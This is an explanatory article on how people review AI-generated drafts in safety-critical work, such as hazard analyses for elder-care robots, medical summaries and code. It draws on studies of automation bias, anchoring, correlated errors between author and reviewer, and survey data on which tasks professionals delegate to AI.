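# Human review of AI-generated work in safety-critical fields

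## What is human oversight of AI-generated work, and why does safety depend on it?

Human oversight of AI-generated work means a qualified person checks an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a calculation or code, before anyone relies on it. The check matters most in safety-critical work, where an undetected error can kill or injure people or cause a major accident. Doctors, engineers, programmers and regulators now draft part of that work with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and produce text or code on request. A person then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

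*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) uses humanoid robots for elder care in private homes as a running example. A company building such a robot might have an LLM draft its hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the robot could cause harm. A safety engineer must sign the analysis before an outside assessor will certify the robot. If the draft rates unexpected arm motion as low severity, the engineer can see that row and correct it. The rating would suit a supervised factory cell, but Siddique points out that the same motion is critical in a home, because a resident with dementia may not react to a warning signal. The draft might also omit a hazard entirely, such as a resident forgetting that she has taken her medicine, asking the robot for it again, and getting a second dose. To find that hazard, the engineer has to think about the robot as if the list did not exist.

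Developers of such tools expect the engineer to do both jobs. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), an expert must review, classify and accept each generated aviation hazard scenario before it enters a certification document. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) pauses after each major section and displays a request for items to add, remove or expand, and a warning that it may have missed some hazards. This gives the engineer a chance to correct the analysis, but the engineer still has to think of the correction.

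### Reviewing a product and supervising a machine

The phrase "human oversight" often refers to a different job from reviewing AI-generated work. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), it usually means watching over an AI system while it runs. A pilot using an autopilot, for example, must monitor instruments that change by the second, notice trouble and take over in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a newer version, in which an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or the web, and its user approves actions along the way, often faster than anyone could examine them.

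The engineer with the hazard list has a finished document, access to the design files, and days or weeks to read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight broadly enough to cover both this job and a pilot's. Under its definition, people monitor an AI system's operation and output, intervene when professional judgement or the rules call for it, and succeed to the extent that they make harm less likely or less severe. But the conditions of the two jobs differ so much that applying evidence about pilots to document review needs care.

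Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, examines the difference in nuclear regulation, where a technical review may last months and a licensing case years. The slow pace helps because reviewers have time to reason, the work passes through more than one layer of staff, and each decision needs a written justification that others can challenge. It also creates dangers, because reviewers grow used to a tool that is nearly always right, and each layer may assume that another has done the checking. Stein concedes that direct evidence from nuclear review is scarce because the tools are new, so this part of the argument rests largely on analogy with medicine, aviation and air defence.

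### Why safety-critical fields check twice

Second checks are much older than LLMs. In nuclear engineering, someone other than the designer verifies a design. Software teams have a second programmer read a change before it goes into the product, and pharmacists and nurses double-check high-risk medicines. Breast screening shows most clearly what the second person adds. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that two readers per mammogram is the standard in Europe, while one is the norm in the United States. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 screens, the first reader found 616 cancers and a second reader, who could not see the first reader's verdict, found 82 more. The second reading led to 612 additional recalls, 530 of them for women in whom follow-up tests found no cancer.

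The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is weaker for medicines. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. The original researchers doubted that this difference was clinically relevant. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* offers a likely reason. In its observational data, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced what the second nurse looked for, and those checks did not significantly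 reduce errors.

Independent review means a check by someone whose errors do not depend on those of the author or the author's tools, so having a second person check the work is not enough by itself.

- **People.** The reviewer did not write the work and does not answer to the person who did.
- **Methods.** The reviewer reaches the result by another route, for example by recalculating by hand what the author calculated with software.
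- **Information.** The reviewer starts from the original evidence and has not yet seen the author's answer. A second nurse compares the prepared dose with the doctor's order before looking at a colleague's check.

Reviewers can have one kind of independence without another. Two engineers who have never met are independent as people, but they share a method if they both put their questions to the same LLM. An engineer who begins with the AI's hazard table has already given up independence of information.

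### The arithmetic of a double miss

Suppose that, of the errors in a piece of work, the author misses a share *a* and the reviewer would miss a share *b*. If their misses are independent, both miss a share *ab*. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 20%, both miss only 2% of the errors, even though neither check is especially good on its own.

That changes if the two tend to miss the same things. Score each error 1 if the author misses it and 0 otherwise, do the same for the reviewer, and let φ (phi) be the correlation between the two scores. The share that both miss is then the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, and for yes-or-no scores the covariance is φ times the two standard deviations:

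share escaping = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

For the same *a* and *b*, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. A correlation of φ = 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or six percentage points, to the share of errors that escape, bringing it to 8%. An independent reviewer would miss two of every ten errors that the author missed, but this reviewer misses eight. In a test on errors drawn at random from the whole set, this reviewer would still detect 80%. At φ of about 0.67, the highest value possible with these miss rates, the reviewer catches none of the errors that the author missed, and the whole 10% escapes.

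An author's and a reviewer's misses can be correlated even if the two have no contact. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derived the product-plus-covariance form for a radiologist who reads mammograms with the help of detection software. They traced the covariance to the cases themselves, since some tumours are hard for everyone to detect. Suppose half the hazards in a system are easy, so that author and reviewer both find all of them, and half are hard, so that the author misses 20% of those and the reviewer 40%. Their average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but 4% of all hazards now escape both of them, twice the 2% expected if their misses were independent. Strigini and colleagues noted that software which did especially well on the cancers that readers find hardest could therefore be very useful even if it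 did much worse on most others.

A Norwegian breast-screening trial shows how large φ can be among real readers. In the trial, reported in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023), four radiologists read each woman's images separately, two of them using only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. Of the 230 cancers the screening found, one two-dimensional reading missed 84 and the other missed 78. If the misses had been independent, both readings would have missed about 12% of the cancers. In fact, 55 cancers, or 24%, were missed by both, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.5. Nine of the 55 were invisible on two-dimensional images, but excluding them lowers φ only to about 0.47. These estimates are rough because one of the two readers also had computer-aided detection and the count excludes cancers that surfaced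 between screenings.

English breast screening data give a higher φ. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the decisions of two readers who did not know each other's verdicts. Among the 6,856 women diagnosed with cancer at that screen, or at or before the next one, the first reader passed 49% as clear, the second passed 46%, and both passed 43%. These figures give a φ of about 0.8, which overstates shared error because many of the cancers were found only at the next screen and may not have been visible earlier. Both datasets concern pairs of people, so neither gives a value for an engineer paired with an LLM, but they make it hard to take φ = 0 as the default.

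### Automation bias and the unaided baseline

The formula treats *b* as a fixed property of the reviewer, but *b* may change when the reviewer has an AI draft. Strigini and colleagues already doubted that readers measured without the software would perform the same way with it.

The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the engineer never thinks of the second dose of medicine. This is called an omission error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output despite available evidence against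 it, as when the engineer leaves the arm motion at "low" while knowing who will live with the robot. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% correct to 45.5% when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was wrong.

Judging whether a tool helps or harms requires an unaided baseline, a measure of how well the same people do the task without AI. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients with correct computer advice, with incorrect advice and with no advice. In the simplest scenarios, correct advice reduced the prescribing errors they failed to detect by 38.3% compared with no advice, and incorrect advice increased them by 33.3%. On those figures, the advice would do net harm only if it were wrong more than half the time. A tool can therefore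 improve average performance while causing errors that its users would not have made alone, so evaluations need to consider both.

A single baseline for a whole job can also mislead, because professionals rarely hand over the whole job. In selective delegation, they give some parts to AI and keep others, usually by their own judgement. The robot engineer might let the LLM format the tables and cross-reference the standards but write up the hazards without it. Miss rates then differ from one part to the next, so the baseline has to match the part the AI took over.

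### What "effective" could mean

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer must have: sufficient power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An engineer who has no authority to delay the robot's release lacks sufficient power, however good the review. Even an engineer who meets all four conditions may miss most of the problems, and laws that require human oversight do not specify what result it should be compared with.

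Effective review could mean that the reviewed draft is better than the AI's work alone, or that it is no worse than what the human would have produced alone. Gaube and colleagues set a higher standard, which they call synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

A worked example by Siddique shows how an engineer reviewing an AI's draft can produce a worse safety analysis than the engineer would alone. In the example, the engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues in a system, and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer reviewed the AI's draft and remained just as able to find issues, the two together would find about 95%. Siddique instead assumes that the draft narrows the engineer's search, that most of the effort goes into verifying what is already there, that the engineer drops some findings the AI did not share, and that management has cut the time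 by 40%. The engineer then finds under 9% of what the AI missed, and the signed analysis covers 68% of the issues, three percentage points more than the AI alone but seventeen fewer than the engineer alone. Siddique chose these values for illustration and nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so the example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

Correlation alone could not make the signed analysis worse than the engineer's own. However strongly two sets of misses overlap, the share that both miss cannot exceed the share that the reviewer misses, so a reviewer who kept an unaided miss rate of 15% would let through at most 15%. The signed analysis can be worse only if the engineer searches less well with the draft in hand than without it, or discards correct findings. Which comparison matters depends on what the draft replaced. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night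 gains if a reviewed AI reading is better than the AI's reading alone. A company whose engineers used to write the hazard analysis themselves has to meet a stricter test, because the reviewed draft must be at least as good as the analysis they would have written.

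## Which tasks do professionals give to AI, and which do they keep?

In surveys and interviews, doctors, engineers and programmers mostly say they let AI do the reading and writing but make the final decision themselves. They differ more about checking, which some hand to AI often and others rarely.

These answers cover four kinds of task, all of which come up in the hazard analysis for the elder-care robot. The first is gathering and summarising evidence from accident reports, standards and design documents. The second is drafting the hazard table. The third is checking the table against the design and looking for missing hazards. The fourth is deciding whether to accept a severity rating or sign the analysis.

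### Doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed figures by task. The association surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them reported which of 17 uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. The table shows seven of those uses. The association did not sort them by kind of task, so the second column is an interpretation.

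| Use of AI | Kind of task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | Gathering | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | Drafting | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | Drafting | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | Gathering | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | Drafting | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | Drafting | 14% | 18% |
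| Assistive diagnosis | Checking or deciding | 12% | 17% |

Assistive diagnosis is the closest of the seven uses to a medical decision, and the least common. It is also hard to classify, because its role depends on when the doctor asks. Doctors who ask AI for a second opinion after reaching a diagnosis are checking their own work, but those who ask before looking at the evidence have handed over part of the decision. Physicians make a similar distinction for their patients. While 68% want patients to use AI at least sometimes for questions about medicines, 49% would rarely or never want them to use it to interpret pathology results.

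The percentages measure how many doctors use AI for a task at all, not how often they use it or how closely they read the result. Participation was voluntary, and nobody verified the answers. After 2024, the association also expanded its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include partly completed questionnaires, so the growth between the two years is approximate.

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey report, however, describes the same 81% as physicians with "any awareness or use" of AI. This group combines the 72% of all respondents who named at least one use and the 9% who did not know which uses their practice offered.

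### Safety professionals and engineers

Drafting is also common in workplace safety. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) covers 247 examples of AI use from 14 sectors that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, oversees. An anonymous survey from August to November 2024 supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff contributed the rest. About a quarter (25.1%) involved health and safety documents such as risk assessments, while 3.2% involved analysing past incidents. In a broader classification, 21% involved controlling plant or equipment, such as autonomous quarry vehicles. People who work with such systems supervise a running machine instead of reviewing a document.

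These shares describe a collection of examples and may not match British industry as a whole. The researchers found respondents largely through LinkedIn, had no time to pilot their open-ended questions, and used an automatic classifier that put a third of the examples in "Other". Their category for documents includes validating risk assessments as well as generating them, so the 25.1% mixes drafting with checking. The survey answers are also two years old.

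A newer American survey has a larger sample but less detail about tasks. Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,053 professionals in workplace safety, operations and risk management, which the software company conducted with the National Safety Council, a non-profit body. Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in safety programmes and 62% reported moderate or limited use, for purposes such as hazard identification, incident prediction and compliance. These figures don't distinguish companies that use AI to find hazards from those that use it to format reports. Wolters Kluwer sells software for this work, so it benefits if adoption looks widespread. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*, an article in the council's magazine, quotes the survey report's recommendation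 to use AI for "decision support, rather than decision authority", though companies may not follow this advice.

*Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) is based on 33 interviews at 28 organisations, including NASA, defence contractors and small electronics manufacturers. Engineers wanted AI for repetitive or data-heavy work, such as extracting requirements from documents of up to 1,000 pages, copying customers' specifications into forms, and searching the records of past missions. Some organisations also used AI for a first check, flagging possible problems for a person to examine. In safety-critical work, experienced engineers still decided whether to accept a result.

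The sample leans towards organisations with an interest in AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, and eight of the 28 organisations develop AI or sell design software. Some interviewees also described tasks they hoped AI would do, rather than tasks they already give it.

For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held focus groups with ten senior engineers at four companies that make embedded software, the code that runs inside machines. The companies used AI to write code, generate test cases and prepare compliance documents. One participant thought human supervision worked best when the engineer "keeps control of the method". Another said that a developer could not simply take the AI's code and had to rewrite it. The researchers invited people already working on AI projects, so a typical embedded-software team may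 delegate less.

O'Neil, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Findings of Practitioner's Perspectives on AI Adoption in Engineering Processes*, studied the views of engineers in the UK and the US for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety specialists. They report that early adopters have met many obstacles, and they want safety specialists to learn how to assess proposals for using AI in engineering. The findings are an early selection from an exploratory study, so they can show what worries engineers but not how common any practice is.

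### How much checking do people delegate?

The evidence conflicts on whether professionals give checking tasks to AI. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), 70% of respondents used AI at least a few times a week to complete code or generate short pieces of it. Only 36% used it several times a week to fix bugs, and 25% to test software.

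*Generation and Verification* (2026) reports a different result from a pilot at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. Developers there had an AI assistant with separate tools for generating and verifying code. They used the verification tool most, both on their own code and on code the assistant had generated.

The two findings may be compatible. The German engineers were answering about whatever tools they had, while the AUMOVIO developers had a checking tool built for automotive code. Engineers may delegate more of their checking once they have a tool designed for it.

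Chip designers use AI less for checking work than for searching and summarising. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 engineers at a large chip manufacturer and counted how often each use of AI came up. The engineers mentioned summarising meetings 18 times, searching for information 17 times, coding 11 times, debugging seven times, and proofreading or syntax checking twice. One engineer could account for several mentions of the same use. The researchers also chose people who used AI heavily, and errors in chips do not always endanger anyone.

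### Why people keep some tasks and hand over others

Many engineers want to delegate work because it is tedious. A NASA engineer told Edwards and colleagues that writing and reviewing documents, checking compliance and generating reports had taken up a quarter of the time on one project. The general manager of an electronics manufacturer wanted engineers to spend their time on decisions and problems instead of data entry. But one respondent in the German software study feared that "all we will have left are the slow and tedious parts". Another expected that developers would have to understand, review and test code that AI had written.

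People also prefer to delegate work that they can check quickly. The chip engineers in Moss and colleagues' study broke their work into small pieces, and one of them found the AI reliable with 10 to 20 lines of code but erratic with 100. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same preference among product managers at Microsoft, who plan what software should do. The study surveyed 885 of them between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. One respondent could not trust the AI's output without a quick way to check it. Product management is not usually safety-critical, but this study looks more closely than the others at why people delegate.

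It is hard to know which tasks suit AI, so professionals who delegate only what seems easy can still choose badly. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

People tend to keep work they expect to be blamed for. One Microsoft product manager had handed a newsletter over to AI but pointed out that it still went out under the manager's name, so any mistakes would reflect on the manager. When physicians ranked seven regulatory changes that might make them trust and adopt AI, 31% put clear liability rules first. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines for software teams, allows AI to automate routine tasks whose results people can verify, but not to make or finalise decisions that are critical to security or performance.

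Professionals keep some tasks because they distrust AI. An engineer at a robotics start-up told Edwards and colleagues that AI-generated code frequently needed rewriting. Participants in Sun and Staron's focus groups worried that an LLM may give different answers to the same request, which makes results hard to reproduce for certification.

Professionals also keep tasks for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the AI's output. Some product managers did their own writing because they saw it as their craft. Several defence companies kept work away from AI because they could not send confidential data to an outside service. People therefore do not always keep a task because they consider it too dangerous to delegate.

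Professionals do not always make this choice themselves. Siddique reports that some vendors claim AI can cut certification effort by 60 to 80%, and asks whether managers who see a draft appear in minutes will still give engineers time to think about unusual cases. At Microsoft, 47% of the product managers who did not manage others said their manager encouraged them to use generative AI, and one complained of having "no choice".

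### When a clerical task settles a judgement

When professionals have AI summarize information but make the decision themselves, the AI can still affect that decision by leaving out relevant facts. If an AI summary of a patient's chart omits an old allergic reaction, a doctor who relies on the summary will choose a drug without knowing about the reaction.

Summaries can also misreport what they include. Eleven of the chip engineers in Moss and colleagues' study had trouble with the way AI read documents. For example, it would take an answer from the cell next to the correct one in a table, or from a footnote instead of the main text. An engineer could notice such a mistake only by looking at the original document.

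Choosing test cases has a similar effect. Engineers at one of the companies in Sun and Staron's study already used AI heavily to generate them. Suppose an AI system writes the tests for the robot's arm, and the resident stands still in every one. The arm may pass them all, and a reviewer reading the results will find nothing wrong, because none of the tests included the resident reaching for a cup.

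Engineers sometimes describe a check as clerical work. One at a small electronics manufacturer listed comparing old and new revisions among the tedious parts of the job, but added that a missed change could become a real problem. An engineer at a robotics start-up thought AI could help validate sensor data, which includes choosing which readings to show the customer. Edwards and colleagues recommend AI for this work because it is systematic, although they acknowledge that telling reliable readings from unreliable ones often takes engineering judgement.

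Drafting can also involve making decisions. A care plan contains treatment choices, so a doctor who edits an AI's draft starts with those choices already made. The doctor can change any of them, but first has to notice a reason to.

Professionals can therefore ask whether a later reviewer could see what the AI left out. If an LLM reformats a hazard table, the reviewer can compare the old table with the new one. If it selects ten accident reports from a thousand, the reviewer has to go back to the other 990 to judge the selection. The selection can hide a hazard from everyone who works on the analysis afterwards, even though it feels as clerical as the reformatting.

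*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes deciding the AI's role, and how to check its work, separately for each unit of work. It argues that the same AI system may suit one part of a workflow but not another, and that requiring human review of every contribution does not by itself determine what the reviewer should examine. If the evidence for a piece of AI-generated work is insufficient, engineers should reject the work, use a fallback chosen in advance, or refer it to someone with authority to decide.

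*What Should I Do?* offers a more modest remedy, in which the AI lists its assumptions and the alternatives it rejected so that a person can confirm them before work continues. The robot engineer could then see that the AI had dropped a test in which the resident reaches for a cup. But the engineer would not learn from the list about a test that the AI had never generated.

Companies can also change which tasks they give to AI. One company in the HSE collection used GPT-4, an LLM, to write safety documents but kept it out of high-risk operations. Over the next three years, it planned to extend AI to inspections, permits and real-time hazard detection. The safeguards that suited low-risk documents may not suit these uses.

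### When author and reviewer use the same model

An author and a reviewer can each delegate a small task and end up relying on the same model. The robot engineer might ask an LLM to draft the hazard table, and the outside assessor might ask the same LLM to summarise it and suggest gaps. Both could truthfully say that a person made the decision, but a medication hazard that the model overlooks could be missing from both the draft and the list of gaps.

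Confidentiality rules could make it more common for colleagues to share the same AI tools. The chip engineers whom Moss and colleagues studied used AI tools that their employer ran on secure servers. An employee of a defence start-up told Edwards and colleagues that the company ruled out ChatGPT and allowed only part of Microsoft's Copilot. Where an employer approves only one or two tools, colleagues who review each other's work are unlikely to use different ones.

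Some companies are also adopting AI for both writing and checking code. One of the companies in Sun and Staron's study was moving towards pipelines of AI agents that help write, compile, test and deploy software. At AUMOVIO, a single assistant offers both generation and verification. When developers there use it to verify its own code rather than a person's, the author and the checker may share the same weaknesses.

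Hardly any data exist on how often this happens. None of the seven questions in the HSE survey covered the tools reviewers used. Sun and Staron's interviews show that engineers use AI for both code and tests, but not whether the same model produces both. Finding out would require a survey that asks both the author and the reviewer of the same document which models they used, and for which parts.

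### What people say they check and what researchers have observed

Most of the evidence that people check AI-generated work carefully comes from their own reports. The company that used GPT-4 for safety documents told the HSE that its managers "rigorously analysed" them. Its entry in the HSE database lists human oversight as a control measure, but the assurance field, which could include audits or performance tests, contains only "N/A". The managers may well be thorough, but readers can't verify this from the entry.

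Engineers often expect their existing reviews to catch AI errors that they miss themselves. None of the chip engineers whom Moss and colleagues interviewed saw inaccuracy as a reason not to use AI, which the researchers attribute partly to the code reviews and tests that follow. Verification and validation take up more than half of the development effort at chip companies. Some engineers at NASA and other large aerospace organisations also believed that design reviews, which already catch human mistakes, should catch an AI's. The engineers may be right, but both studies relied on interviews, and neither measured how many AI errors the reviews caught.

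People's reports of how often they use AI are not very accurate. Ulloa and colleagues compared Microsoft product managers' reported use with logs of their queries and found a rank correlation of only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked people in the same order. Some of the gap may arise because the logs covered one Microsoft assistant, while the survey asked about generative AI tools in general. Still, it should be easier to report how often one uses AI than how carefully one checks its work, so claims about careful checking deserve at least as much caution.

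In the same survey, 67% of the product managers without staff said they were aware of issues such as bias and misinformation in AI tools, but only 49% said they regularly took steps to reduce those issues. The 49% is self-reported, and what people do can differ greatly from what they report, as observation showed for nurses' double checks of medicines.

The AUMOVIO pilot is closer to observation because it recorded what developers did with the assistant during real projects. They often used the verification tool, which is good evidence that they wanted to check code but does not show how many errors they found or whether they kept looking after the tool reported none.

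## How could delegating part of the work weaken an independent check?

An AI draft can change what a reviewer looks for and how carefully they look. Psychologists described most of these effects in factories and cockpits decades before LLMs existed.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in automated industrial plants. A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An engineer can retrace every row of a finished hazard table but could still overlook missing rows, because an incomplete table can look acceptable.

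*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots in simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. According to Stein, some pilots in this line of research had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did in the simulator. People may therefore be poor judges of how they will treat an AI's mistakes.

### Anchoring on the draft's frame

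Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgements, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Their work concerned estimates, but Siddique argues that a list of hazards can have a similar effect. An LLM trained on general robotics literature might sort the elder-care robot's hazards into mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who reads that list will easily think of another collision, but the list won't help the engineer think of a resident who asks for her medicine twice, because that case fits neither category. Stein calls this "hypothesis narrowing" and expects it in nuclear review too, where an AI's summary of the issues could keep reviewers from exploring weak signals and unusual cases.

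A marking experiment suggests that it can be hard to move away from a first answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. In the version where the fair mark was 8, teachers who believed that a colleague had given the 5 still ended up 1.4 points away on average. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise from scratch, so some of that gap may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking. The first answer was also a single number, and nobody knows whether a list of hazards influences reviewers as strongly.

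### Checking what is there instead of looking for what is missing

A reviewer can finish checking a draft, but the search for omissions has no clear end, and an hour of it may find nothing. If a hazard table has 200 rows and each takes three minutes to check, an engineer with 15 hours will spend ten on the rows and have five left to look for hazards the table omits. Siddique estimates that reviewers typically spend 60 to 70% of their effort on verification, but this is a guess informed by research on other kinds of automation.

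Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain over-reliance in terms of attention. In the studies they reviewed, people became complacent about an automated system when they also had manual tasks that competed with it for their attention. On this account, over-reliance is partly a result of workload, and telling people to be more careful does not give them more time. Bainbridge describes an earlier study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

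In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an aid fails to announce. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events requiring a response, but it failed to announce six events out of 100. All six were visible on the instruments, which the students knew to be accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka's text gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy.

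Aided students still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for unaided students. The aid prevented more errors by prompting students than it caused by failing to prompt them, even though they became much worse at noticing events themselves.

Following a target with a joystick takes constant attention, so the effect may be smaller for an engineer reading at a desk. The rows of a hazard table also take up attention, but the engineer can return to the search the next day.

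### Doubting a finding that the AI lacks

When the engineer and the AI both list a hazard, the agreement reassures the engineer. When only the engineer lists it, the engineer may wonder whether it belongs in the analysis. Siddique expects engineers to drop some correct findings for this reason.

Skitka distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the evidence against the automated advice, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Either could explain why the aided students in the flight experiment followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each one was wrong.

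Some doubt is reasonable. Suppose the engineer is 70% sure that a hazard is real, and the AI lists 65% of real hazards and never lists a false one. If the AI does not list this hazard, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers the engineer's confidence to about 45%:

(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3) ≈ 0.45

This calculation assumes that the AI had an average chance of finding the hazard. If the hazard depends on how people with dementia behave at home, and the AI rarely finds such hazards, its omission is almost no evidence against the hazard, and the engineer should stay close to 70%. Doubting a hazard because the AI omitted it will therefore do the most damage with the kinds of hazard the AI is worst at finding. Even at 45%, a hazard that could kill someone belongs in the analysis until somebody has ruled it out.

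### Losing attention when errors are rare

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Bainbridge adds that operators will not monitor a machine well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Companies tried to keep operators alert by having them write down instrument readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who has to tick a box beside each row can do so without noticing what the row says.

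Experiments on visual search have found a related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who review documents can take breaks and reread, but Stein warns that as they get used to a reliable tool, they may start to treat a lack of flags as evidence that there is no problem. An aid that is right 95% of the time might then cause its worst failures only after users have learned to trust it.

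A more accurate AI may improve safety by less than its accuracy suggests if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If a draft contains ten errors and the reviewer misses 20% of them, two remain. If a better model makes only four errors but the reviewer now misses half, two still remain. These numbers are invented, and a better model could easily leave fewer errors after review. An organisation has to measure both the error rate and the miss rate to know whether it does.

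### Sharing a model

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once, as when two backup pumps lose their shared power supply. An LLM can cause this kind of failure when both the author and the reviewer use it.

How much a second run of the model helps depends on why the model missed something the first time. If it missed a fresh random 35% of the hazards on each run, only about 12% would escape both. But if it misses the same hazards every time, because it learned little about them in training, the full 35% escape. The real figure is probably in between, since LLMs can answer the same request differently. A different model would help more, but only to the extent that it misses different hazards, and two models trained on much of the same text may miss many of the same ones.

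Using the same tool can also make people's errors more alike. In the experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and participants made almost no errors on most types of image, but they did make errors on the one type for which a biased AI gave them wrong recommendations. Two reviewers who use such an AI will tend to make the same mistakes even if they never meet, which raises the correlation between their errors in the double-miss formula.

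A second person who relies on the same aid may add little. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The average crew missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals. This was a weak form of double-checking, because the pairs shared a screen and the second member also had arithmetic problems to solve. The result is still relevant to companies that expect a second signature to make up for a shared tool.

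People may also give too much weight to an AI's agreement with them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated AI predictions as statistically independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both read the same image, a misleading shadow can lead both to the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

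### Do people distrust AI instead?

The same radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Partly for that reason, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people simply defer to machines.

Goulas and colleagues also looked for distrust of AI by telling some teachers that an AI had given the wrong mark and others that a colleague had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from the AI, the opposite of what we would expect if they distrusted AI. They left a gap of 1.6 points from the fair mark for the AI and 1.4 for the colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the gap was 22% larger for the AI. When the mark of 5 was too generous, because the fair mark was 2, the researchers found no significant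 difference.

Teachers deferred to the harsh AI although they rated it less favourably than the human marker. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this deference to perceptions of the AI's ability, but the support for that explanation is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker in both versions of the experiment, and they gave these ratings after marking the exercise. For review, the important result is that a poor opinion of AI did not lead these teachers to correct it more.

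Other experiments show a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Skitka's students who had the aid thought it announced about 81% of events, fewer than the actual 94%, but they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 82% of participants who had not been warned about errors reported noticing that the AI made them. Among all the participants with AI help, those who accepted more of its bad advice tended to find it more helpful.

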